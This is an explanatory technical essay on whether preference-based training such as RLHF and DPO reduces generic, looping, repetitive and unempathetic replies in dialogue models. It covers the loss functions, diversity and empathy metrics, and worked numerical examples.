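# Whether preference-based training fixes generic and repetitive replies in dialogue models

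## What the failures are and how chat models are trained

A chat model is a program that takes a written message and produces a written reply. It is built on a language model, a neural network that takes in text and gives every possible next token (a word or a piece of one) a probability. The program picks a token, adds it to the text and repeats until the reply is complete. Developers first pretrain the network on a huge body of general text. They then use supervised fine-tuning (SFT) to train it to reproduce example replies. Most developers now add preference training, in which people or another model compare replies and the training shifts the chat model towards the replies they prefer.

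People complained that chat models were dull and repetitive before preference training was introduced. Conversation models of the mid-2010s answered "I don't know" to almost anything, and language models of 2019 could repeat one phrase until they reached their length limit. Whether preference training fixed these faults or replaced them with others depends largely on the fault.

### Five failures

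A *generic reply* is one that would fit almost any message. For example, someone writes that their flatmate has left without paying the last month's rent, and the model answers, "I'm not sure what to say about that."

*Looping* is when a model repeats the same text within one reply. For example, a user asks how to look after a sourdough starter, and the model answers "Feed it every day and keep it warm and keep it warm and keep it warm", repeating the last phrase until it reaches the length limit.

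*Repetition across turns* is visible only across a whole conversation. For example, a user might describe a job interview, then how badly it ended, then the rejection letter. The model's three replies all open with "That sounds really hard" and close by asking how the user feels. No single reply repeats itself, and the first is quite good.

No single user can spot *sameness across samples*, because each reply is usable on its own. For example, if a hundred people ask a model to name a grey cat, ninety might get "Smokey", and a rival company's model might suggest the same name.

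The last failure is the *unempathetic reply*. For example, a user writes that their dog died this morning, and the model answers that Labradors live about twelve years on average and that a vet can arrange cremation. The reply is specific and accurate, but cold. Researchers measure perceived empathy, which is how empathetic a reply seems to raters, regardless of whether the model feels anything.

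Fixing one of these failures can leave another unchanged or make it worse. Li, Roller and colleagues (2019) found this in *Don't Say That! Making Inconsistent Dialogue Unlikely with Unlikelihood Training*, using a model that chatted about Wikipedia topics. The model copied too much. 44.1% of the short word sequences in its replies also appeared in the text it was replying to, compared with 16.0% for people. Training against copying cut this to 22.9%, but repetition within replies rose from 1.4% to 3.7%. Training against repetition within replies instead cut that repetition to 0.1% but left copying at 42.6%. Similarly, a model can be empathetic without being varied. If it answers every bereavement with the same well-chosen sentence, it might satisfy each reader, but its replies will still be far too similar.

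### Supervised fine-tuning

In SFT, developers collect messages paired with good replies, written by people or increasingly by other models. At each position in an example reply, the network receives the message and the example so far, and assigns a probability to the token that actually comes next. The loss, the number that training tries to make small, adds up how badly it did:

L = − Σₜ log p(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

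Here x is the user's message, y is the example reply, and t is a token's position in the reply. A token adds 0.69 to the loss if the model gave it probability 0.5, and 4.6 if the model gave it 0.01. As Lambert (2026) points out in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, this is the same loss as in pretraining, except that developers usually mask the user's message so that only the reply counts.

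This loss scores one token at a time, always after a prefix taken from the example. In use, the model must continue from its own output, including any mistakes, and SFT on fixed examples doesn't train it to do that. The loss is also computed only on good examples. *RLHF Deciphered* (Chaudhari, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2024) compares SFT to behaviour cloning, which trains a machine to copy an expert's actions and tends to work poorly on unfamiliar inputs.

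### Why imitation produced "I don't know"

Li, Galley and colleagues (2015) published the classic study of generic replies, *A Diversity-Promoting Objective Function for Neural Conversation Models*, years before today's chat models. They trained a network on 20 million pairs of lines from film subtitles, then searched for the most probable replies to each message. For "How old are you?" the top reply was "I don't know", and "Twenty-five" ranked far lower. Four stock phrases, including "Oh my god", made up 32% of the model's output from the subtitle data, although "I don't know" occurs in only 0.45% of its training sentences.

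A generic reply can be the most likely one even when few people would give it. Suppose 3% of people, when asked their age, say they don't know, and the other 97% name an age, spread evenly over sixty values. Each age then has a share of about 1.6%, so "I don't know" is the most likely reply. The same happens with other questions, because a few per cent of people say "I don't know" to each one while the specific answers split the rest. The network in this example has learned the right probabilities, but its replies are dull because it always picks the most likely one.

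Li and colleagues could have drawn replies at random instead, according to their probabilities. They preferred to change what the search was looking for. Their rule picks the reply T to a message S that maximises

log p(T | S) − λ log p(T)

The first term is the usual one, the probability of the reply given the message. The second subtracts the probability of the reply without any message, weighted by λ. This penalty is large for "I don't know", which is likely whatever anyone has said, and small for "Twenty-five", which is rare in general but likely after a question about age. When λ = 1, the quantity is the mutual information between this message and this reply, which is why the method is called maximum mutual information. By Bayes' theorem, the rule can also take the form (1 − λ) log p(T | S) + λ log p(S | T), which favors replies that would let someone guess the message.

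The researchers kept the training loss unchanged and applied their rule only when choosing a reply. Because the penalty falls on fluent sentences as well as dull ones, the first version tended to select ungrammatical replies, so they limited the penalty to the opening words. With that fix, distinct words rose from 0.56% to 1.84% of all words produced on the subtitle data, and overlap with the real next line rose by about a third. On Twitter conversations, judges preferred the second form of the rule to the ordinary model by a modest but statistically clear margin. Their instructions were to favour specific replies, so that result reflects specificity more than overall quality.

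A specific reply isn't necessarily kind, either. In one published example, the message was "I'm losing my grip." The ordinary model replied that it didn't know what the speaker was talking about. With the new rule, the reply was "I'm the only one in the world."

### Why it produced loops

Looping has a similar history. In *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019) had GPT-2, an OpenAI language model from that year, continue 5,000 passages. With greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable next token, 73.66% of the continuations ended in a loop, defined as a phrase repeated at least three times at the end, compared with 0.28% for human text. They also found that each time a phrase repeats, the model gives a further repetition a higher probability. This held for the vast majority of phrases they tried, even randomly chosen ones.

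Their explanation was that people do not write the most probable text. People avoid stating the obvious, so they often use less likely, more informative words, which a search for maximum probability tends to exclude. Their remedy, nucleus sampling, draws the next token at random from the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to a chosen total, such as 0.95. This cut loops to 0.36% without retraining.

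Welleck, Kulikov and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Text Generation with Unlikelihood Training*, put the blame on the loss. It spreads its attention over the whole range of possible tokens, they argued, while greedy decoding depends entirely on which one comes top. And it trains the model to predict one token, never to carry a whole passage through, so small errors pile up. They added a second term, the unlikelihood loss:

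− Σ log(1 − p(c | preceding text))

where c runs over tokens that should not come next. In the stronger version of the method, the model first writes a continuation of its own, and the tokens that belong to a repeated four-word sequence become the unwanted ones. Under greedy decoding, 44.2% of the four-word sequences in the ordinary model's continuations were duplicates, against 0.6% in human text. Combining this version with a simpler token-level one brought the figure to 5.8%, or to 1.3% with beam search, which keeps several candidate continuations going at once. Crowdworkers preferred the new model's continuations to the ordinary model's 82% of the time.

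Both remedies worked, which suggests that a loop requires both a model with the feedback effect and a program that keeps picking the top token. Researchers have not settled where the feedback comes from. *A Simple Contrastive Learning Objective for Alleviating Neural Text Degeneration* (2022) traces it to a loss that treats a wrongly repeated word like any other wrong word. According to *What a Cross-Model Fixed-Point Census Can and Cannot Arbitrate About Repetition* (2026), one camp still attributes it to repetition in the training text and another to the trained network itself.

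Looping has not gone away either. *Don't Repeat Yourself* (2026) treats word-for-word loops as a current problem for people who run these models. *When Can One Neuron Fix Repetition Loops in LLMs?* (2026) describes a looser kind, in which a numbered list continues but its entries become the same answer. The usual fix is to penalize any token that has already appeared, but this has side effects. At a high setting, it turned one model's standard refusal into "I cannot help with thus".

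*Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?* (2025) reports that loops became less severe as models grew and the example replies used in fine-tuning improved, then came back strongly in reasoning models, which write out long chains of working before they answer. A modern chat model that never loops is therefore weak evidence that preference training fixes repetition, because size and better examples might explain the absence of loops.

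### From comparisons to a score

Unlikelihood training already did two things that plain SFT does not. It trained the model on text the model had written itself, and it marked some of that text as bad. But someone had to define "bad" in advance, which is easy for a repeated four-word sequence and much harder for a reply that is merely cold.

Preference training avoids this problem by asking people to compare replies. In the standard recipe, the SFT model produces two replies to the same message and a person marks the better one. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) describes this recipe before proposing a shortcut. Lambert gives an example in which a user is panicking about a presentation tomorrow. The first reply amounts to "you'll be fine, stop overthinking it"; the second acknowledges the stress, suggests one practice run and recommends some rest. Most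 people can say which reply they would rather receive, though few could write a formula for the difference.

The next step turns comparisons into scores. The Bradley-Terry model, an old statistical model of paired contests, assumes that each reply y to a message x has a hidden score r(x, y), and that the chance of a judge preferring reply 1 to reply 2 is

P(y₁ beats y₂) = exp r(x, y₁) / [exp r(x, y₁) + exp r(x, y₂)] = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂))

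where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Only the gap between the scores matters. Equal scores give a 50% chance, and a lead of one point gives 73%.

A *reward model* supplies the scores. Usually it is a copy of the SFT model with an extra layer that outputs a single number for a whole reply. Its loss on one comparison is

− log σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l))

with y_w the preferred reply and y_l the rejected one. If the reward model puts the preferred reply one point ahead, the loss is 0.31; one point behind, and it is 1.31. Training on many thousands of pairs pulls the scores into line with the judges' choices. It also averages over the judges: as Chaudhari and colleagues note, the result may match no individual's taste.

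The score depends on one message and one reply. What the model said to the other ninety-nine cat owners does not enter into it.

### Training against the score

Reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, then trains the chat model to earn high scores. It takes a message, lets the model write a complete reply, gets the reward model's number for it, and adjusts the network so that high-scoring replies become more probable. The goal is to maximise

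E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

The first term is the average score of the model's own replies. In the second, π is the model in training and π_ref is the *reference model*, normally the SFT model it started from. KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far π's probabilities have moved from π_ref's, and β sets how heavily this movement is penalized. According to Rafailov and colleagues, this *KL penalty* keeps the model within the range of replies that the reward model scores accurately, and helps to stop the replies collapsing into a few high-scoring ones.

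Setting the basic updates side by side shows what has changed since SFT:

SFT: ∇ log π(example reply | x)

RLHF: r(x, own reply) · ∇ log π(own reply | x)

The symbol ∇ log π stands for the change to the network that would make a reply more probable. SFT makes that change at full strength for every example. The reinforcement-learning update, shown here in its simplest form without the KL penalty, makes it for replies the model has just written, in proportion to their score. In practice, the algorithms compare the score with a baseline, so that a reply worse than expected becomes less probable. If the model starts repeating itself during this training, the reward model scores the repetitive reply and can give it a low score. SFT doesn't correct such replies because it trains only on the examples, which do not contain them. Reinforcement learning can also correct vague replies if the judges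 whose preferences trained the reward model disliked them.

The training signal is coarse because each reply, perhaps several hundred tokens long, gets a single score that doesn't show which sentences earned it. The standard set-up also covers only one exchange at a time. Lambert notes that messages come from a fixed collection and that the model's reply doesn't affect the next message. The score can reflect whether a reply repeats earlier turns if the message includes them, but it doesn't account for whether the reply makes the rest of the conversation monotonous.

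InstructGPT, the 2022 OpenAI model whose training method later chat models followed, used roughly 10,000 examples for supervised fine-tuning (SFT), comparisons on 33,000 messages for its reward model, and another 31,000 messages for reinforcement learning. Leading developers now run many rounds of preference training and combine it with other methods, such as reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, so a finished product rarely shows the effect of preference training alone.

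### Direct preference optimization

Reinforcement learning is expensive and can be unstable. Rafailov and colleagues showed that the same goal has a solution in which the reward can be written in terms of the chat model's own probabilities. Direct preference optimization, or DPO, substitutes that expression into the reward model's loss and trains the chat model on the pairs directly:

− log σ( β log [π(y_w | x) / π_ref(y_w | x)] − β log [π(y_l | x) / π_ref(y_l | x)] )

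Each fraction is a reply's probability under the current model divided by its probability under the reference model. The two models are identical at the start, so the loss begins at 0.69. It falls as the preferred reply's fraction grows relative to the rejected reply's. Training gives more weight to pairs that the model still ranks in the wrong order, and when the researchers removed this weighting, the model could degenerate.

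Like RLHF and unlike SFT, DPO uses rejected replies, training the model to make them less likely relative to preferred ones. Its weakness compared with RLHF is that the pairs are fixed before training, and often neither reply came from the model being trained. For Olmo 3 and SmolLM 3, two open models from 2025, the developers took preferred replies from a large Qwen model and rejected ones from a very small Qwen model. Such data may never include the bad habits peculiar to the model being trained. Lambert sees this as one likely reason DPO tends to perform slightly worse than reinforcement learning in comparisons.

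A second possible reason is that the formula rewards only how much the preferred reply gains in probability relative to the rejected one. The loss is the same whether the preferred reply becomes twice as probable and the rejected one half as probable, or the preferred reply falls to half its old probability and the rejected one to an eighth. In practice both often fall, which Lambert calls preference displacement. The lost probability must go to other replies, possibly ones that are not in the training data and that no judge has compared. How much this matters in practice is not well known.

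## How generic, repetitive and unempathetic replies are measured

Each of the five failures has its own measures, and some are much more reliable than others.

### Generic replies and loops

The direct way to find generic replies is to ask people. For Meena and LaMDA, two chat models that Google built in the early 2020s, crowdworkers judged whether each reply made sense in context and whether it was specific to that context. The specificity rating identifies generic replies. Collecting these ratings is slow and expensive, and it has to be repeated for every new model.

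A cheap alternative is distinct-n. An n-gram is a run of n successive words, and the score for a set of replies is

distinct-n = number of different n-grams / total number of n-grams

The shares of distinct words that Li and colleagues reported for their film-subtitle model are called distinct-1 scores. A model that answers "I don't know" to everyone scores very low, but generic replies can score high if their wording varies. *Evaluating the Evaluation of Diversity in Natural Language Generation* (Tevet and Berant, 2020) lists five replies that crowdworkers wrote to the question "So what did I miss in the first 20 minutes?" They include "Not much" and "It was pretty dull", and all five mean that nothing happened. Yet 14 of their 15 two-word sequences are different, so their distinct-2 score is 0.93. A second set, with meanings that range from "Nothing, really" to "You won't believe what happened!",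 scores only slightly higher, at 1.0. Distinct-n also tends to fall as replies get longer, because common words recur, so a model can raise its score by writing shorter replies.

Loops are easier to count because the repetition is literal. One method is a yes-or-no rule, such as Holtzman and colleagues' test for a repeated phrase at the end of the text. The other is the rate of duplicate n-grams within one reply, which Welleck and colleagues used with four-word sequences:

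repetition rate = 1 − (different n-grams / total n-grams)

"Feed it every day and keep it warm and keep it warm and keep it warm" contains 13 four-word sequences, 5 of which repeat earlier ones, so its repetition rate is 38%. If the loop continued to the length limit, the rate would approach 100%. The yes-or-no rule misses a loop that stops partway through the reply. The rate detects such a loop, but it also counts the repeated chorus of a song. Neither method reliably detects a numbered list whose entries are all the same short answer, because the changing numbers break up the sequences.

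### Sameness across samples

To measure sameness, researchers have a model answer the same message many times. Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, collected 16 replies to each of 500 messages and calculated two quantities. If D is any score for the variety of a set of texts, then

per-input diversity = average over messages of D(all 16 replies to that message)

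cross-input diversity = D(the first reply to each of the 500 messages)

Per-input diversity is low if a model gives similar replies each time it receives the same message, such as always suggesting "Smokey" when asked to name a grey cat. Cross-input diversity is low if its replies to different messages resemble each other, as generic replies do. A model that tailored its reply to each message but never varied its reply to the same message would have high cross-input diversity and zero per-input diversity.

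Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, use four versions of D.

*Expectation-adjusted distinct n-grams* (EAD) corrects distinct-n for length. Suppose the replies contain T n-grams, U of them different, and the vocabulary has V tokens. The score divides U by the number of different items that T random draws from V equally likely items would produce on average:

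EAD = U / [V · (1 − ((V − 1)/V)ᵀ)]

With V = 50,000, the expected number of different n-grams is about 3,100 for 3,200 draws and about 23,600 for 32,000 draws. A text ten times as long therefore needs only 7.6 times as many different n-grams to get the same score. The correction is only partial because words in real text are far from equally likely. The score also still measures wording rather than meaning.

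*Embedding distance* is an attempt to measure meaning. A separate network turns each reply into an embedding, a list of numbers that places texts with similar meanings close together. The cosine between two embeddings is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are unrelated, and the score is

embedding distance = 1 − average of cos(eᵢ, eⱼ) over all pairs of replies

*NLI diversity* uses a natural language inference model, which estimates whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither. For each pair of replies, researchers subtract the probability of contradiction from the probability of implication, average over both orders and call the result sᵢⱼ:

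NLI diversity = 1 − average of sᵢⱼ over all pairs of replies

A score near 0 means the replies imply one another, 1 means they are logically unrelated, and anything above 1 means they contradict each other on balance. If a model takes both sides of a moral dispute, Karouzos and colleagues cannot determine whether the contradiction reflects a range of views or inconsistency. They also match sentences by position, first with first and second with second, so two replies that make the same points in a different order can look less alike than they are.

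The *Vendi score* estimates how many really different replies the set contains. Researchers put the cosines for all K replies into a K-by-K table, divide by K and calculate the table's eigenvalues λᵢ, which show how far the replies spread out in separate directions:

Vendi score = exp(−Σ λᵢ log λᵢ)

The Vendi score of K replies is 1 if they are all identical and K if they are all unrelated. Suppose a model names sixteen cats, using only "Smokey" and "Ash", and the embeddings of the two names are unrelated. The score is 2 if there are eight of each name and 1.26 if there are fifteen Smokeys and one Ash. Because the score uses the same embeddings as embedding distance, agreement between the two measures is not independent confirmation.

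### How well diversity scores match human judgment

Tevet and Berant tested scores by deliberately changing how varied a set of replies was and checking whether the score rose and fell with it. Their first test changed the temperature, a setting that affects how the model picks tokens. At a low temperature the model nearly always picks the most likely token, and raising the temperature makes it pick unlikely tokens more often. They generated sets of ten replies at temperatures from 0.2 to 1.2.

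The second test isolated content. Crowdworkers wrote five replies that differed as much as possible in what they said, then chose one of their own replies and rephrased it five times. A good score should put the first kind of set above the second. These were the rank correlations for dialogue replies, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no relationship:

| Measure | Follows temperature | Separates new content from rewording |
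|---|---|---|
| Distinct n-grams | 0.89 | 0.34 |
| Sentence-BERT embeddings | 0.80 | 0.59 |
| Human raters | 0.81 | 0.63 |

Distinct n-grams tracked temperature more closely than human ratings did, which led Tevet and Berant to conclude that temperature mostly changes wording rather than meaning. Distinct n-grams were also poor at detecting differences in content. With the best possible cut-off, they sorted 67% of the dialogue sets correctly, compared with 79% for embeddings, 81% for human raters and 50% for guessing. The gap between embeddings and human raters was wider on the other two tasks, at 0.77 against 0.85 for story endings and 0.68 against 0.78 for completions of three-word prompts.

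A rise in distinct n-grams is weak evidence that a model's replies vary more in meaning. During Olmo 3's training, for instance, lexical diversity held steady or rose while semantic diversity fell.

Human ratings of diversity have problems too. In pilot tests, raters gave low scores to sets that were varied but badly written, so Tevet and Berant asked later raters to judge quality first and then ignore it when rating diversity. Raters also struggled with sets of more than ten replies. The sets came from crowdworkers and 2019 models, and Shypula, Li and colleagues (2025) point out in *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content* that developers usually train and test embedding networks on text written by people. It is less certain that diversity scores work as well on the polished prose of current chat models.

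### Rating empathy

No formula measures empathy, so researchers ask judges to rate it. In the Lend-an-Ear framework, which Kumar and colleagues published in 2026, judges answer six questions about a supporter's behavior on a scale from 1 ("not at all") to 5 ("very much"). Validating emotions, encouraging the person to say more, and paraphrasing to show understanding count in the supporter's favor, while giving unsolicited advice, shifting the focus to oneself, and dismissing emotions count against.

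In *Discourse Diversity in Multi-Turn Empathic Dialogue*, Zhan, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026) reverse the three negative scales and average all six. A reply that did none of the six things would score 1 on every scale and average 3.0 after the reversal, slightly above the 2.90 average of the human supporters in the paper's test conversations. The average therefore gives as much weight to avoiding mistakes as to offering comfort, so the six separate scales are more informative.

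The researchers used another language model, gpt-oss-120b, to score each reply after showing it three expert-scored examples. They checked its scores on 50 conversations using weighted kappa, a measure of agreement that gives partial credit for near misses and is 0 at chance level and 1 for perfect agreement. The model's average kappa with the median of three experts was 0.58, compared with 0.52 to 0.58 between pairs of experts. The model therefore seems to be about as good a judge as another expert, although the comparison slightly favors it because the median of three experts' scores is less noisy than one expert's score. The check also used averages over whole conversations, but the researchers use the model to judge single replies.

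Agreement varied widely between scales, which the averages don't show. The model's agreement with the experts was 0.76 on unsolicited advice but only 0.35 on dismissing emotions, where the experts' agreement with each other was only 0.35 to 0.51. Dismissing emotions is probably the scale closest to the cold reply about how long Labradors live, so a study could miss the failure that users complain about. The experts were also reading transcripts, and their ratings may differ from those of the people who wanted comfort.

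### Tactics and stickiness

A reply can get high ratings even if it uses the same tactics as the previous reply. To detect this, Zhan and colleagues label each sentence using ten empathy tactics that an earlier team drew from the psychology literature. The examples here are invented replies to someone whose dog has died. The last column shows how accurately an automatic tagger finds each tactic, measured by F1. This score falls when the tagger misses a tactic or reports one that isn't there, and a perfect score is 1.

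| Tactic | What the sentence does | Example | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice | Suggests something to do | "Try putting some photos in an album." | 0.87 |
| Assistance | Offers help | "I'm here if you want to talk." | 0.85 |
| Emotional expression | Gives the supporter's own reaction | "I'm so sorry." | 0.79 |
| Empowerment | Praises the person's character or strength | "You will get through this." | 0.79 |
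| Information | Gives facts or resources | "Some charities run pet-loss helplines." | 0.76 |
| Paraphrasing | Restates what the person said or feels | "It sounds as if the house feels empty." | 0.76 |
| Questioning | Asks in order to understand better | "What was she like?" | 0.94 |
| Reappraisal | Offers another way to think about events | "Nothing you did caused this." | 0.59 |
| Self-disclosure | Shares a similar experience | "I lost a dog last year too." | 0.78 |
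| Validation | Treats the feeling as normal | "Anyone would be heartbroken." | 0.82 |

The tagger is a fine-tuned language model and averages 0.80. Humans wrote all of its test sentences, so the scores do not measure its accuracy on chat models' replies.

*Tactic stickiness* is the probability that a tactic T in one reply appears again in the next:

stickiness = P(T in reply t | T in reply t − 1)

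Suppose a user has just received a rejection letter after an interview. The model replies, "Anyone would feel crushed after that. Try writing down what went well." The user says that this isn't helping, and the model answers, "Your disappointment makes complete sense. Maybe call a friend tonight." The two replies share no two-word phrase, so their bigram overlap is zero. But the second reply repeats both tactics from the first, validating the user's feelings and then giving advice, so stickiness is 2/2 = 1.

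The measures also disagree in real conversations, though less clearly. Zhan and colleagues found that chat models' stickiness was about double that of human supporters. BERTScore, which compares two texts using word embeddings, was almost the same for successive replies from people (0.87) as for those from chat models (0.86). But bigram overlap was four to five times as high for the models, so counting shared word pairs would have revealed at least part of the problem.

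Longer replies tend to score higher on stickiness because they have room for more tactics, so more of them recur by chance. If a supporter picked tactics at random each time, the chance of any one recurring would equal the share of the ten tactics that a typical reply contains. The human supporters wrote about 21 words and used 1.97 tactics per reply, which would give a stickiness of 0.20 by chance. Their measured stickiness was 0.27. Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model with a plain instruction to be empathetic, wrote 70 words and used 4.49 tactics per reply, which would give 0.45 by chance. Its measured stickiness was 0.51. By this rough calculation, which assumes that all ten tactics are equally common, nearly all of the gap between the human supporters and the model comes from the number of tactics per reply.

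A better check compares how often a tactic appears after a reply that contained it with how often it appears after one that did not. Zhan and colleagues used it on real conversations with three older models (GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2). The difference was small for people and large for the models, so length probably doesn't explain everything. Some of the difference could still come from the users, since a person who keeps asking what to do will keep getting advice.

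It is uncertain whether users mind stickiness. In 69 conversations rated by the users themselves, users were less willing to use the system again when stickiness was higher (a correlation of −0.29, p = 0.017). But the researchers tested eight correlations, and only this one was significant. If the tests were independent and there were no real effects, at least one p-value that low would occur about 13% of the time.

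### When the measure decides the answer

Per-input diversity is the variety among a model's replies to the same message, and cross-input diversity is the variety among its replies to different messages. Chatbot users normally see one reply to each message, so per-input diversity could fall to zero without their noticing, unless they repeat a request to get new ideas. Cross-input diversity is closer to a user's experience, since one person sends many different messages. A study that finds less variety across sixteen replies to the same message has therefore not shown that users find the model more boring.

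Sampling settings also change the scores. If a model gives "Smokey" a probability of 80% and one other name 20% at a temperature of 1, lowering the temperature to 0.6 raises "Smokey" to 91%. Kirk and colleagues sampled at 1 and Karouzos and colleagues at 0.6, so their figures are not directly comparable. Karouzos and colleagues tested their settings on an Olmo 3 model that had only been through pretraining. Compared with the model's recommended settings, they lowered EAD by 18%, embedding distance by 11%, the Vendi score by 10% and NLI diversity by 3%. Their settings also raised the nucleus sampling limit from 0.7 to 0.95, which lets in more unlikely tokens, so changing the temperature alone would probably have lowered the scores more.

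The remaining difficulty is that nonsense is varied. Random tokens would get excellent scores on most of these measures. Shypula and colleagues therefore count only outputs that are good enough to use:

effective semantic diversity = number of different valid outputs / number of outputs

If a model writes 16 programs and only 4 of them run, each doing something different, it scores 4/16 = 0.25. A second model whose 16 programs all run but do only 8 different things scores 0.5. For stories, where nothing so clear-cut as running exists, the researchers score each pair of outputs g and g′ as

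V(g) · V(g′) · (1 − Sim(g, g′))

Here V is quality and Sim is similarity, and GPT-4.1 mini rates both from 0 to 1. Two unrelated stories score 0.81 if each has a quality of 0.9, but only 0.09 if each has a quality of 0.3. The score therefore depends entirely on the model judge, and Shypula and colleagues note that little research has tested such judges on diversity.

Preference-trained models were often less varied than SFT models on scores that ignore quality, but more varied on effective semantic diversity. Both findings can be true, as the example of the 16 programs shows. The first model's working programs are all different and half of the second model's are duplicates, yet the second model produces twice as many usable ideas. A score that combines quality and diversity can rise just because the outputs improve, so it cannot show on its own whether a model has become more repetitive.

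Karouzos and colleagues separate the two effects by calculating embedding distance twice, once for all outputs and once for the correct ones. This works for mathematics and code, where a program can check the answer. A message about a dog's death has no correct answer, so a study of supportive replies must rely on human raters or a model judge to decide which replies are good enough to include.

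## What the mathematics of preference training predicts

RLHF and DPO both aim for the best compromise between high reward and closeness to the reference model, and an exact formula describes the model that perfect training would produce. This formula is useful for checking claims that preference training must cure repetition or must cause it.

The mathematics predicts that preference training will almost eliminate replies that judges clearly dislike, including loops and "I don't know". It also predicts that the good replies will usually become less varied, even when judges barely prefer one to another.

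### The ideal trained model

Take a single message, so that x can drop out of the notation. Training looks for the probabilities π(y) that maximize

J(π) = Σ π(y) r(y) − β Σ π(y) log [π(y) / π_ref(y)]

The reward r(y) equals β log exp(r(y)/β), which lets both sums share one logarithm:

J(π) = −β Σ π(y) log [π(y) / (π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β))]

The products π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β) don't add up to 1, so they are not yet probabilities. Call their total Z and divide by it:

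π*(y) = π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z

With this substitution the objective becomes

J(π) = β log Z − β KL(π ‖ π*)

Z depends only on the reference model and the rewards, so training can't change it. The KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are identical. J is therefore highest when π equals π*. Rafailov and colleagues built DPO on this result.

The ideal model multiplies each reply's probability under the reference model by a factor that grows exponentially with the reward, then rescales the results to sum to one. A reply the reference model could never produce stays impossible. Every other reply keeps some probability, and *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) presents this as proof that a KL penalty prevents mode collapse, in which a model concentrates on one or a few outputs. The algebra is right, but that probability can be as small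 as one in a trillion, which users could not distinguish from zero.

### Four replies to a bereaved user

Suppose a user writes that their dog died this morning, and the SFT model has only four possible replies. With β = 0.1, the formula gives these results:

| Reply | Before | Reward | exp(reward/β) | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "I'm so sorry for your loss." | 40% | 1.0 | 22,026 | 86% |
| "The house must feel empty." | 25% | 0.8 | 2,981 | 7% |
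| "What was she like?" | 25% | 0.8 | 2,981 | 7% |
| "I'm so sorry I'm so sorry I'm so sorry..." | 10% | 0 | 1 | 0.001% |

The training has made the loop about ten thousand times rarer, which is an improvement. It has also made the model, which had three good replies, give the stock one nearly every time.

Dividing one reply's final probability by another's removes Z and shows where the narrowing comes from:

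π*(y₁) / π*(y₂) = [π_ref(y₁) / π_ref(y₂)] · exp[(r(y₁) − r(y₂)) / β]

The stock reply started out 1.6 times as likely as "What was she like?" Its reward is 0.2 higher, which multiplies that ratio by e², or 7.4, so it ends up about 12 times as likely. Yet under the Bradley-Terry model, a reward difference of 0.2 means that judges would choose the stock reply over the question only 55% of the time.

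A larger β keeps more variety, at a price:

| β | Stock reply | Each other good reply | Loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 47% | 24% | 4.3% |
| 0.5 | 53% | 22% | 1.8% |
| 0.2 | 68% | 16% | 0.1% |
| 0.1 | 86% | 7% | 0.001% |
| 0.01 | almost 100% | almost 0% | almost 0% |

At β = 1 the good replies keep nearly all their variety, but one user in 23 still gets the loop. The severity of this trade-off depends on the rewards. Real judges would probably score a loop far below a slightly less comforting sentence. If the loop's reward were −5, it would appear only 0.03% of the time at β = 1, and the good replies would appear 49%, 25% and 25% of the time.

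Developers who run several rounds of preference training can narrow a model's range of replies further without changing β. If each round uses the previous round's model as its reference and the rewards stay the same, the exponential factors multiply. Two rounds at β = 0.1 have the same effect as one at 0.05, and the stock reply's probability reaches 98%.

The formula does not favor dull replies as such. The earlier model answers "How old are you?" with "I don't know" 3% of the time and spreads the other 97% evenly over sixty ages. Suppose the judges prefer an age to "I don't know" 62% of the time, which is a reward gap of 0.5, and have no preference among the ages. At β = 0.1, "I don't know" falls to 0.02% and the ages stay evenly spread, so preference training would remove the generic reply without reducing variety. It narrows the range of good replies only when their rewards differ, though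 the bereavement example shows that a small difference is enough.

### Small majorities

Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, describe the same effect as a problem of voting. If two replies are equally likely before training and a share p of judges prefers the first, the odds in its favor afterwards are

[p / (1 − p)]^(1/β)

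The value of β is usually between 0.01 and 0.1, so training raises the judges' odds to a power between 10 and 100. If 80% of judges prefer one reply and 20% prefer the other, the odds are 4 to 1. At β = 0.1, these become about a million to 1, and the model almost never gives the reply the minority preferred.

Whether this sharpening is bad depends on why the judges disagreed. If a fifth of grieving people really want a question rather than condolences, the trained model fails them. If those 20% of judgments are mistakes, sharpening corrects them, as a majority vote would. Slocum and colleagues acknowledge this. In the public dialogue comparisons they used, raters disagreed 37% of the time, and much of that disagreement is probably noise. The Bradley-Terry model can't distinguish the two cases because it records only how often one reply wins.

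One example overstates the effect. In it, judges have no strong preference between two synonyms, yet the trained model uses one of them nearly all the time. If the judges are exactly tied, the odds are 1 to 1, and raising them to any power leaves them unchanged. If 51% of judges prefer one word, the model uses it 60% of the time at β = 0.1 and 98% of the time at β = 0.01. The prediction therefore requires both a slight preference and a very small β.

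Their diagnosis is that β does two jobs at once. The KL penalty splits into two parts:

KL(π ‖ π_ref) = H(π, π_ref) − H(π)

H(π) is the entropy, which is high when a model spreads its probability over many replies. H(π, π_ref), the cross-entropy, is high when the model produces replies that the reference model considers unlikely. Standard training gives both parts the same weight. Soft Preference Learning, their remedy, gives them separate weights:

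E[r(y)] + α H(π) − β H(π, π_ref)

The solution is proportional to π_ref(y)^(β/α) · exp(r(y)/α), and setting α equal to β gives the standard formula. Raising α flattens the distribution over whole replies, whereas the ordinary temperature setting flattens it one token at a time. With α = 0.2 and β = 0.1, the four replies to the bereaved user have probabilities of 63%, 18%, 18% and 0.2%. The first reply's 63% is better than the 86% it gets from the standard method with the same β, but doubling β in the standard method gives 68%, 16%, 16% and 0.1%, so on this small example the new method gains little over a stronger KL penalty.

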